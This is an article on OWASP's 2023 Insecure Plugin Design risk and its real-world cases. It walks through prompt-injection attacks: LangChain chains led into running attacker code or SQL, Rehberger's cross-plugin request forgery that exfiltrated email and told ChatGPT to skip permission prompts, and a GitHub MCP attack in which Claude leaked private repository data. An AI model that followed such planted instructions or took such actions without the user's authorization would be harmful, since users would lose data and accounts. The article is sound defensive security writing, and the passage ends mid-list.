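# Insecure Plugin Design (OWASP LLM07:2023)

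## What the 2023 entry said about plugins

In 2023, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published its first Top 10 list of security risks for applications that use large language models. Insecure Plugin Design was the seventh entry. A plugin here is software that a language model can call to fetch data or act on another system, for instance to look up flights or send an email. OWASP faulted plugins for accepting whatever text the model sent without checking it, and for acting without establishing who had authorized the action. The year in the label LLM07:2023 is necessary because OWASP gave the number LLM07 to other risks in later lists.

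### How a ChatGPT plugin worked

OWASP's drafters worked largely from ChatGPT's plugins. OpenAI pointed out in its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), that a language model can only emit text, and that another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. Plugins supplied that process. A dozen companies built the first ones, including the travel-search company Kayak.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, used Kayak's plugin as their example. It consisted of two text files, a manifest and an API specification, plus a server that Kayak ran. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from others.) The manifest gave the plugin's name, a description for users and another for the model, the kind of login it needed, and the address of the specification. The specification listed the plugin's endpoints,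 which are web addresses that each perform one function. One endpoint had the summary "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates" and took a field called "origin", described in English as the place where the flight starts. The model also used these English descriptions to decide when to call Kayak and what to send.

A request then went through these steps:

1. The user installed the plugin from OpenAI's store and enabled it.
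2. The platform put the plugin's description and endpoints into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.
3. The user typed a message, such as a request for flights to Boston in June.
4. The model compared the message with the description and determined whether the plugin was relevant.
5. The model picked an endpoint from its summary and filled in the fields, and the platform sent the result to Kayak's server.
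6. Kayak's server ran the search and returned an answer, which the model read and rewrote for the user.

The user wrote only the message in step 3. The model wrote the request that Kayak received, which could contain details the user had never typed. Iqbal and colleagues note that these might include the user's country and state. The user and the plugin had no direct contact except at a few moments, such as when logging in.

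A model composes its request to a plugin from everything in its context: the user's message, the plugin descriptions, earlier plugin replies, and any web page or file it has read. In version 1.1 of its list, OWASP (2023) explained that language models do not separate instructions from data, since both reach them as ordinary language. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The planted text can be invisible to a human reader. When the resulting request reaches the plugin's server, it looks like any other.

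Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI required plugins to include a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data, and to use authentication if they acted on the user's behalf. Iqbal and colleagues judged these rules insufficient, and cited anecdotal evidence and some developers' experience suggesting that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

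ChatGPT plugins lasted about a year. OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023, at first for a small group of users and developers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a beta version began rolling out to all Plus subscribers on 12 May. On 6 June, Iqbal and colleagues collected 268 plugins from the store. On 6 November, OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users customize for a particular purpose. GPTs included plugins in the form of GPT Actions, which had much the same structure. According to a notice on OpenAI's community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 or continue existing ones after 9 April. OpenAI is now retiring GPTs too. *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for Enterprise customers.

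Models now commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which programs called MCP servers offer data and functions to models. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, as McCaffrey recounts in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). ChatGPT again has a feature named plugins, but it is a different product. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a bundle of written instructions and connected apps that can run on MCP servers.

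### Two drafts become one entry

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 of the list alone over a weekend in the spring of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, and the OWASP foundation approved the project in May. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson describes using ChatGPT to summarize research papers on the subject, then giving it a few examples from the existing Top 10 list for web applications and asking it to draft a list for language models in a similar format. Volunteers then wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, so a place on the list reflects the voters' judgment rather than a count of incidents.

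In July 2023, OWASP (2023) released version 0.5, an early draft for comment. It had two entries on plugins, neither called Insecure Plugin Design.

"Insecure Plugins", number ten, was about plugins that took free-form text as input where they should have taken separate fields of a fixed type. The two examples were a plugin that accepts a whole web address and one that accepts a raw query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

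"Permission Issues", number six, said that authorization wasn't tracked between plugins, so an attacker could act in the user's name, for instance through indirect prompt injection. One of its three examples was a chain of plugins in which nobody had considered whether one plugin should be allowed to perform an action through another.

The release candidate, version 0.9, was the first to use the title Insecure Plugin Design. OWASP (2023) wrote in its introduction that it had merged two vulnerabilities from the earlier draft into one, but did not name them. They were almost certainly the two old plugin entries, since both were gone and the new entry reproduced all five of their examples and added two more.

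OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August 2023 and version 1.1 on 16 October. The final text has five examples, down from seven. Two come almost word for word from "Permission Issues", one is a broader form of the SQL example from "Insecure Plugins", and two date from version 0.9. The final text omits the example about chains of plugins, but its definition still mentions the failure to track authorization across plugins.

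### What the final entry claims

According to OWASP's definition, once a user has enabled a plugin, the model calls it automatically, and the application around the model may be unable to intervene. The web version, OWASP's *LLM07*, states that the application has no control over the execution. Version 1.1 of the full document says that the application "may have no control", especially when another party hosts the model. Version 1.1's wording is better because a developer whose own code passes along the model's requests can check them first.

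OWASP considered plugins likely to use free-text parameters, which accept any string, with no validation. It explained why in version 0.9. Plugin calls use up part of the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, so developers had an incentive to keep the number of parameters small. The alternative is parameterized input, which uses separate, typed fields with permitted ranges that the plugin checks before use. Kayak's plugin fell between the two. Its "origin" field was separate and named, but it accepted any string in the simplified specification that Iqbal and colleagues print. OWASP gave no figures for how many plugins skipped validation, so "likely" is an expert guess.

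An attacker who can get arbitrary text into a plugin may be able to misuse it in many ways. The worst that OWASP mentions is remote code execution, in which the attacker runs their own programs on the plugin's server. The damage often depends on the other fault, weak access control. The same malicious request does far more damage in a plugin that can delete files than in one that can only read public weather data.

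### Faults of input

Three of the five common vulnerabilities are about what a plugin accepts, and four of the five attack scenarios illustrate them.

A plugin that takes all its parameters in a single text field has no separate values to check for type or range. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker sends crafted text to such a field and studies the error messages, which can reveal what software runs behind the plugin. If that software has a known vulnerability, the attacker exploits it to run code, steal data or gain wider privileges.

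Another plugin may accept a configuration string, which can change how the plugin operates as well as what it looks up. OWASP's example is a plugin that searches a vector store, a database of embeddings (numerical representations of documents). The plugin accepts a connection string that specifies which database to open, and never checks it. An attacker can try other names and host addresses in that string to reach other people's vector stores and copy their embeddings.

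The remaining input vulnerability is a plugin that accepts SQL or program code directly. In the entry's scenario, the plugin accepts only a WHERE clause, the part of a query that selects which records to return, and appends it to a query it has written itself. Although the plugin accepts only part of the query, whoever controls that clause can still change what the whole query does.

OWASP's weather scenario comes from an older example, a plugin that accepts a whole web address, and doesn't exactly match any of the final five vulnerabilities. The plugin supplies a base address and has the model combine it with a query to get a forecast. A malicious user phrases the request so that the finished address points to a site they control. The plugin fetches that page, and its contents enter the model's context as if they were a weather report, so the unchecked input allows prompt injection. In version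 0.5, OWASP had added that the attacker learns the plugin's network address and that the inserted text may give them access to downstream plugins.

### Faults of authorization

The other two vulnerabilities involve the difference between authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which decides whether that caller may perform a particular action. OWASP complained that plugins performed authentication "without explicit authorization to a particular plugin". OAuth, which Analytics India Magazine reported that ChatGPT plugins used, helps to show the gap. It is a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. A user who approves such a connection has agreed that the service may use the account, but the approval does not show that the user asked for the action the plugin is about to carry out.

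The last vulnerability arises when a plugin assumes that the user wrote everything the model sends, and performs any requested action without further authorization. That assumption is false where indirect prompt injection is possible.

OWASP illustrated this with a plugin for managing code. An attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. The model follows them and uses the plugin to transfer ownership of the user's repositories (where a project's source code is kept), which locks the user out. OWASP blamed both missing input validation and weak access control, but access control looks more important. A transfer request with a valid repository name and recipient would pass any check of types and ranges, even if the owner never asked for it.

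This is the only one of the five final scenarios in which authorization is the main problem. Version 0.9 had two more, both from "Permission Issues": an email plugin that sends the contents of a user's inbox to an attacker, and a plugin for the workplace chat service Slack that posts an obscene message to everyone. Removing them shifted the entry's focus towards inputs. That is odd because, although all the scenarios are hypothetical, "Permission Issues" had cited two published exploits against ChatGPT plugins in version 0.5, while "Insecure Plugins" had cited nothing.

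OWASP wrote the entry for plugin developers, and its seven recommendations, from typed inputs to user confirmation, are steps they can take. A separate entry in the same list, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (LLM05), covered the risks of using someone else's plugin. One of its scenarios is a flight-search plugin that an attacker has built to produce fake links and defraud the people who follow them. Such a plugin could still defraud users even if it validated every input and checked every authorization.

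## Plugins that accepted free text: the LangChain vulnerabilities

OWASP's scenarios about unchecked input were hypothetical, but NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes three real vulnerabilities in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, disclosed them in 2023. All three were in "chains", ready-made programs that send a user's text to a model and then act on what the model writes. NVIDIA called the chains plug-ins, but unlike with ChatGPT's plugins, the developer has already chosen the tool and the model only writes the input for it.

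*Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024) summarizes the design as two steps, translating the user's request into another form and then using the result to get data. The llm_math chain translated requests into Python code, APIChain into web addresses and SQLDatabaseChain into database queries.

### From the user's text to the tool

The llm_math chain answered maths questions written in ordinary English, such as a request for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. It inserted the question into a prompt template that told the model to solve a maths problem, and the model replied with Python code. The chain then passed the code to a Python interpreter, which ran it and returned the result.

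NVIDIA's testers typed an order where the chain expected a question. They told the model to repeat some code they had supplied, the model repeated it, and the interpreter ran it. Their code only displayed a file, but nearly any Python program would have worked, so the flaw allowed remote code execution. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability.)

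The trust boundary, the point at which a program stops trusting what it receives and starts checking it, belonged between the model and the interpreter. The design had no adequate check there and mistakenly relied on the template to keep the model's code mathematical. Anyone who could write to the model could determine what code it wrote, and so could influence what the interpreter ran.

APIChain let people query a web service in English. The developer supplied the service's documentation, the model wrote the address to fetch, and the chain fetched it. When NVIDIA's testers announced a new query and named a different address, the chain fetched that address instead. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests the attacker chooses. It is dangerous because a server can often reach machines that outsiders can't, such as an internal database. The fetched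 page could also inject content into later tasks, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023), which rates the flaw 7.5. The user's text could override the service's address because the address was only text in the prompt, although the design treated it as a fixed setting. APIChain needed to check the address just before fetching it.

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) describes how SQLDatabaseChain used a database to answer questions. LangChain's default prompt told the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL, a common database system, and write a query for the user's question. LangChain ran the query, then called the model again with the results to get an answer in English.

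*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains that SQL injection occurs when an application puts user input into a query without proper validation and the database treats part of that input as a command. An attacker normally has to fit SQL syntax into a field meant for data, but an attacker using SQLDatabaseChain needed no SQL because the model would write the whole query from a plain-language request. NVIDIA's testers told the model to ignore its instructions, and the chain ran the query they wanted. Corgea's advisory on CVE-2023-32785, *Langchain SQL Injection vulnerability*, lists a severity of 9.8. The design again relied on the prompt to keep the model on topic, when it should have checked the model's queries before they reached the database.

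### Disclosure and LangChain's response

Someone outside NVIDIA first reported the llm_math flaw to LangChain in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA, which had found the flaw independently, requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had no immediate mitigation. INCIBE's record dates from 5 April. LangChain had fixed the exploit by version 0.0.141.

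NVIDIA reported the other two flaws to LangChain on 20 April, and both still appeared to be exploitable in version 0.0.193. On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a CVE into a separate package, langchain_experimental. NVIDIA published the details with LangChain's approval, partly because LangChain had removed the chains from its main library.

The removal may have been less complete than that. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-32786 langchain* (2023) lists the request-forgery flaw in every version before 0.0.329, whereas Corgea's cutoff for the SQL flaw is 0.0.247, so APIChain apparently stayed vulnerable for longer.

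Moving a chain to another package mainly warns developers about what they are installing and doesn't make the chain safe to run. The package's description, reproduced in CERN's *langchain-experimental 0.4.1* (2025), still says that parts of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox. The same design also reappeared. Safety's *langchain-experimental* lists a later mathematics chain that passed untrusted input to a function that used eval, a Python command that runs text as code. In LangChain's main library, a chain for querying graph databases allowed database injection through prompt injection, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024).

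### Why the prompt could not protect the tool

NVIDIA traced all three flaws to the mixing of instructions and data that makes prompt injection possible. It concluded that developers should treat everything a model writes as potentially malicious, and as under the control of anyone who has been able to put text into its prompt. Harang's version was to build plugins as if they faced the internet directly. (OWASP's 2023 list also had a separate entry on unchecked model output, later renamed Improper Output Handling.)

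LangChain pointed out that a model can also produce a destructive request by mistake. A check before the tool runs helps in that case too, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone intended harm.

Newer models resist some of these attacks. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, built a program that rewords a prompt until a model passes harmful input to a vulnerable MCP tool. The model they used, GPT-5.4, often cleaned up suspicious values before sending them. In one case, the program needed seven rounds of rewording before the model passed the text on intact.

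Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, tried to strengthen this resistance without changing the tools' code. They added security warnings to tool descriptions and had GPT-4o reconsider each call. Across 792 malicious prompts, the share with at least one successful attack fell from 64% to 0.13%. The tool still needs its own checks, because an attacker who keeps adapting, as Sun and colleagues' program does, is a harder test than a prepared set of prompts, and some servers accept calls that never pass through a model.

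### Redesigning the weather plugin

OWASP's weather plugin shows how those checks can work. In the original design, the plugin fetches a URL that the model assembles. A safer version accepts two fields, a city and a number of days. It looks up the city in its own list and rejects any name it doesn't find. It also rejects any number of days that isn't a whole number from 1 to 7. It then builds the URL itself, always using the forecast service's domain.

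| Attempt | Plugin that accepts a whole URL | Plugin that accepts a city and days |
|---|---|---|
| Load a page from the attacker's site into the model's context | Works | Fails, because neither field can hold an address |
| Reach a machine on the plugin's private network | Works if the plugin's server can connect to it | Fails, because the plugin contacts only the forecast service |
| Request 10,000 days of forecasts | Depends on the forecast service | Fails the range check |
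| Request a city that the user didn't ask about | Works | Works |

The last attempt succeeds because the request is well formed, like the repository transfer in OWASP's code-management scenario. The redesign also doesn't protect against a forecast service that returns malicious text.

Much of the protection comes from the list of cities. If the plugin accepted any string as a city and pasted it into the address, an attacker might add characters that changed the rest of the request. This problem is common in MCP servers. All 1,856 MCP tools that Shi and colleagues examined declared their fields and types, but a string field still accepts free text unless the server checks what the string contains. Sun and colleagues found an example in lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages. One of its tools extracted a project number from a web address and used it in a file path without checking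 that it was a number. An attacker could replace the number with a path and read files outside the intended folder.

OWASP's SQL example has a similar fix. The plugin can accept a column, a comparison and a value instead of a whole WHERE clause. A plugin that searches orders might permit the columns "status" and "date" and the comparisons "equals", "before" and "after". The developer writes the query in advance with a placeholder for the value, and the database receives the value separately, so it never runs it as a command. Placeholders work only for values, so the plugin has to check the column and the comparison against its lists before putting them into the query.

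LangGraph, LangChain's companion library for building agents, had this gap in 2025. It can save an agent's conversations in a database and search them with a filter made up of keys and values, such as the key "user" and a person's name. The developers used placeholders for the values but pasted the keys straight into the query. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes how someone who controlled a key could add a condition that is always true and retrieve every saved conversation. Its example is a hypothetical company that lets staff choose which field to search in their own chat history.

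OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), published on 10 December 2025, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-67644 with a severity of 7.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) notes that it affected only applications that accepted keys from untrusted sources. Version 3.0.1 fixed it. The attack requires no prompt injection. Because it exploits an old type of web vulnerability in a new kind of software, it supports OWASP's advice that plugin developers follow its existing standard for checking input in ordinary applications.

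### When a tool needs free text

OWASP recommended typed fields where possible and, elsewhere, a second layer that parses the model's text into typed calls. For llm_math, that layer could be a small parser that accepts only numbers, arithmetic operators and a few named functions, and does the calculation itself, so the model's text would never reach a Python interpreter. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (October 2025) similarly recommends identifying the operation needed from the model's response, then mapping it to a fixed set of permitted functions.

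Some inputs, such as the body of an email, have to remain free text. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* suggests confining free text to that field. Its example plugin takes a message ID, an operation such as "reply" or "forward", and a free-text body. The plugin can strip any HTML from the body and require a forwarded message to go to someone in the user's address book.

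OWASP advised developers to inspect the remaining free text carefully for harmful operations. This is the weakest of its input recommendations, because the developer has to anticipate what an attacker will try. Shi and colleagues describe a tool called Markdownify that converts any web page to plain formatted text, so its developers can't limit it to one domain. It originally checked only that the address wasn't empty. A contributor then blocked private network addresses and anything other than ordinary web links, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around the filter. For example, a domain name that looks public can point to a private machine.

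Inspection is even less reliable for program code because there are many ways to write the same operation. Safety lists a vulnerability in langchain_experimental that let attackers bypass an earlier fix and run arbitrary code. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (November 2025) calls sanitization insufficient for agents that generate code, because attackers can evade filters and manipulate trusted library functions.

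A developer could avoid the problem by never accepting code, but the tools would lose much of their usefulness. The parser for llm_math could add up six Fibonacci numbers if the model wrote them out, but it couldn't run a simulation or use a method its developer hadn't thought of. Similarly, a database plugin that permits only three columns can't answer an analyst's question about a fourth.

If a tool must run code, a sandbox limits the damage by isolating that code from the rest of the system. Harang describes an application that wrote Python to analyse a data table and draw plots. It checked that each question was on topic and allowed only a limited subset of Python. NVIDIA's team got past both defences, because the restricted Python still gave indirect access to a module that can run operating-system commands. Harang's short-term answer was to block the application's release. For the long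 term, he recommended a temporary sandbox, in which a successful attacker would get a command line for about 30 seconds, with no external network.

Malicious code still runs in a sandbox. It can return a false result and read or alter any data there, so it matters what data the developer puts in. For open database queries, the nearest equivalent to a sandbox is a read-only account limited to the tables it needs. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes an experiment in which the chatbot's account could access every table and run any statement, so an outside visitor to the website could too.

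OWASP's last piece of advice on input was to test plugins by analysing their source code and by attacking them while they run. Sun and colleagues' program does both. It first looks for paths from a tool's fields to a dangerous function, then tries to get a model to trigger each one. It found the vulnerability in 120 of 130 flawed servers, compared with 47 for a scanner that only probes running servers and 35 for one that mainly evaluates tool descriptions. The comparison favours the new program, because it had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 servers, but it also found at least 53 of the other 63.

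### How common the fault remains

NVIDIA's October 2025 advice lists running model-written code among its team's three most significant findings from assessments of dozens of AI applications. Developers may start by running generated code to draw plots, then do the same for calculations and database queries. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the applications had the problem.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. It found command injection, in which a server passes unchecked input into an operating-system command or a database query, in 38 of them (9.2%). It found server-side request forgery in 29 (7.0%). These counts are estimates because they rely on automated signals such as slow responses. Padilla, who worked alone, verified 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds by hand. The tests covered only servers that required no login, which are probably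 less secure than average.

One of the verified cases is much like OWASP's weather plugin. The server had a tool that would fetch any address. Padilla pointed it at the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines get credentials, and the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for a baseline request. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, although Padilla didn't retrieve any credentials. The fix was to limit the tool to a list of approved domains.

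Other studies give very different rates because they count different things. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran automated code analysis on 222 repositories of MCP servers and found at least one weakness in 86%, but many such weaknesses may be impossible to exploit. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and reported 106 new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 376 repositories. That figure is a minimum because they looked for only three types of flaw and counted a case only when a model had triggered it with a visible effect.

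Most reported vulnerabilities involve unchecked input. Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 43 of the vulnerabilities (81%), untrusted input reached a sensitive operation such as a command or a file read. Only six were cases of unauthorized access. Repairs took an average of 37 days, and four of the 41 repairs the researchers examined left the server exploitable.

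## Plugins that acted without the user's authorization: the ChatGPT cases

Typed inputs cannot stop every harmful request, because a request from an attacker can be well formed. Examples include the repository transfer in OWASP's code-management scenario and a request to make a private repository public on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

### How a web page could use someone's email account

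Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this problem in 2023. According to *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he first noticed it with a plugin from the travel company Expedia. He had ChatGPT open a web page, and text on the page made it start a flight search he hadn't asked for.

ChatGPT had become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. Web browsers have a well-known version of the problem, cross-site request forgery. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a command to a device such as their home router, and the router accepts it because it came from the user's own browser. Rehberger called the ChatGPT version cross-plugin request forgery, in which content that arrives through one plugin makes the model call another with the user's authority.

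An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more access. Zapier's could read a user's email and work with their Google Drive and Slack accounts, once they had granted permission through OAuth. He combined it with WebPilot, a plugin for reading web pages:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page, and ChatGPT fetches it through WebPilot.
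3. ChatGPT follows the instructions and gets the user's latest email through Zapier.
4. ChatGPT summarizes the email and adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
5. ChatGPT opens that address through WebPilot, and the attacker's server receives the summary as part of the request.

The attacker only needs to control some of the text on the page. ChatGPT sometimes asked the user for permission, so Rehberger also instructed it not to.

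Authentication worked throughout, but Zapier couldn't tell whether the user wanted this email read. It responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation. A plain confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have told ChatGPT to open the link.

### Chat with Code

Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes how Rehberger looked for other plugins with the same problem. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth, which suggested that they could act on someone's account or reach personal data, so these were the most worth checking. He tested a small sample over a few weeks and found more vulnerable plugins, but didn't say how many, and the total number is unknown.

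One of the vulnerable plugins he found was Chat with Code, which worked with GitHub repositories and allowed a more destructive attack. A malicious page could use it to create repositories, steal private code and make all of a user's private repositories public.

OpenAI's rules said that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, yet it had approved Chat with Code. Rehberger contacted the company at least four times about such problems and got little response. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had, apparently by accident, posted an issue (a bug report or comment) on GitHub while Chat with Code was enabled. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking the confirmation rule but left other vulnerable plugins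 in the store.

Read-only plugins were dangerous too. In a browser, a forged request is mainly dangerous if it changes data, because the browser normally stops the attacker's page from reading the reply. ChatGPT put the reply into the same context as the attacker's instructions and had several ways to send it out. Both plugins in the Zapier attack only fetched data, so a confirmation rule limited to requests that alter data could have missed the whole attack.

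### Login flaws that needed no prompt injection

On 13 March 2024, Salt Security (2024) announced that its research team, Salt Labs, had found three authentication flaws in how ChatGPT plugins handled OAuth. In an OAuth login, the service issues a code that represents the user's approval. Each flaw let an attacker misuse that code.

One flaw was in ChatGPT's installation process. ChatGPT sent the user to the plugin's website for approval and installed the plugin when a code came back. An attacker could instead get a victim's browser to deliver a code that installed a malicious plugin connected to the attacker's credentials. The plugin might then receive anything the victim typed. TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* explains that OAuth normally prevents this with a random value that ties the code to the person who started the login. ChatGPT used a value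 that an attacker could guess. According to SecurityWeek, the victim had to click a crafted link but didn't have to confirm the installation.

PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, had a worse flaw because exploiting it required no action from the victim. Salt demonstrated it on AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about GitHub repositories. SC Media reported that AskTheCode requested a login token from PluginLab by supplying a member ID, and PluginLab never checked that the request came from that member. An attacker could supply someone else's ID and access that person's GitHub account.

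Several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI, allowed redirect manipulation, an attack much older than ChatGPT. The plugins didn't check the address the login code would be sent to, so an attacker could send a victim a link containing the attacker's own address, receive the code and take over the victim's account with the plugin.

The companies fixed all three flaws, and Salt found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The remedies are well understood: a random value, an identity check and a list of permitted addresses. They would not have stopped Rehberger's attacks, in which the user, the login and the plugin were all genuine.

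*Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) looked for a simpler lapse by sending requests to plugins' servers from outside ChatGPT. Of the store's 1,038 plugins, 173 returned valid data. The paper classes all 173 as having broken access control, which seems too harsh because it lists 141 of them as having no authentication, and some of those may have offered only public information. The other 32 are more worrying because they were supposed to require authentication. Of these, 24 returned data without it and eight accepted a token that their own manifests had exposed. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but said the problems were outside its scope.

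### What a dishonest plugin could do

Rehberger's attacks used legitimate plugins. Iqbal and colleagues also considered plugins that might be malicious. They listed possible attacks, read the manifests and API specifications of 268 plugins, then installed and tested the ones that looked risky. They did this between 6 June and 31 July 2023, and included a few plugins that appeared after the first 268.

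| What the plugin might be able to do | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for instance with misleading recommendations | 37 |
| Collect excessive data about users | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's machine | 2 |

The two plugins in the last row managed remote servers. ChatSSHPlug prompted users to type their password or private key into the chat, while AutoInfra1 prompted them to add the plugin's key to their server's list of authorized users. A less serious case was AMZPRO, which helped users write product descriptions for Amazon. Its description contained an instruction to reply in English, which ChatGPT followed for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the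 plugin.

These are counts of plugins that could have carried out an attack. The researchers didn't mount any attacks or establish that any developer meant harm. They note that bugs or poor security practices could explain what they saw.

OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. Iqbal and colleagues disagreed and said that users and plugins were also at risk. Their objection is stronger for users, since someone who gives a stranger the key to their server is in danger even if ChatGPT is secure. At least one plugin developer had also reported a problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, but it had not been fixed.

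### The same fault in GitHub's MCP server

Confused-deputy attacks continued after ChatGPT's plugins ended. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets a model work with a user's repositories. In the demonstration, the user had one public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue containing instructions on the public repository, where anyone can post issues. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. The data included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

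This attack needed only one connector, because GitHub's server supplied the attacker's text, the private data and the means of publishing it. Keeping plugins apart therefore isn't a complete defence. Rehberger had suspected in 2023 that a single plugin might be enough for an attack.

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing its server, because the server only carried out requests from an authorized user's agent. In August, GitHub (2025) added a partial defence that scans MCP calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common kind of leak, but it wouldn't catch personal details such as a salary or plans to move.

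### Narrower permissions

One remedy is to give the plugin less authority. OAuth lets a service divide access into scopes, such as permission to read email but not send it. If Chat with Code's token hadn't covered visibility settings, the malicious page couldn't have made anything public. It could still have stolen private code that the plugin was allowed to read.

Limiting access to particular repositories would help more. Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and suggests a rule limiting it to one per session. Under that rule, the agent in its demonstration could not have opened a private repository after opening the public one. But the rule also blocks ordinary work, such as copying a fix from one repository to another. Permissions set in advance have to cover everything the user might want, so an attacker can usually find something harmful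 that they allow.

### Asking the user

Asking for confirmation comes closer to establishing what the user meant to authorize, since only the user knows that. Rehberger wanted users to see which plugin ChatGPT was about to call and what data it would send. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that ChatGPT Actions, the successors to plugins, asked for approval without giving any such context. A user who can't see that an email summary is about to go to an unfamiliar address has little basis for refusing.

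Users also tire of frequent prompts. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users chose "Always Allow" and stopped watching. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

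Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. A second group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules. Participants in that group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

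The experiment involved an overeager agent rather than an attacker, and 18 actions are too few to show how people behave after months of prompts. Still, there is little reason to expect people to do better against an attacker who has tried to make the request look routine. Confirmation is most useful for rare and serious actions, such as making a repository public, where the user has a reason to stop and read.

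### Tracking where the instructions came from

Under "Permission Issues", OWASP's draft of July 2023 recommended a more ambitious defense, in which developers track all content from plugins and give each call the lowest authorization of any plugin that contributed to the prompt. In the Zapier attack, the prompt contained text from a public web page, which carries no authorization to read email, so the call to Zapier would have failed under this rule.

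The draft also proposed two cruder rules: call only one plugin for each user message, and never call a sensitive plugin after any other. Either would have stopped the Zapier attack, but also would have prevented a user from asking ChatGPT to read a web page and email a summary to a colleague. The final entry's seven recommendations kept user confirmation but dropped both of these rules and the rule about lowest authorization. Dropping the two cruder rules mattered little, but the lowest authorization rule was OWASP's only proposal that dealt directly with the confused deputy.

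Researchers have since developed the idea under the name information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels data instead of plugins. This matters for a connector like GitHub's, which returns both strangers' comments and the owner's private files. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels:

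- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted.
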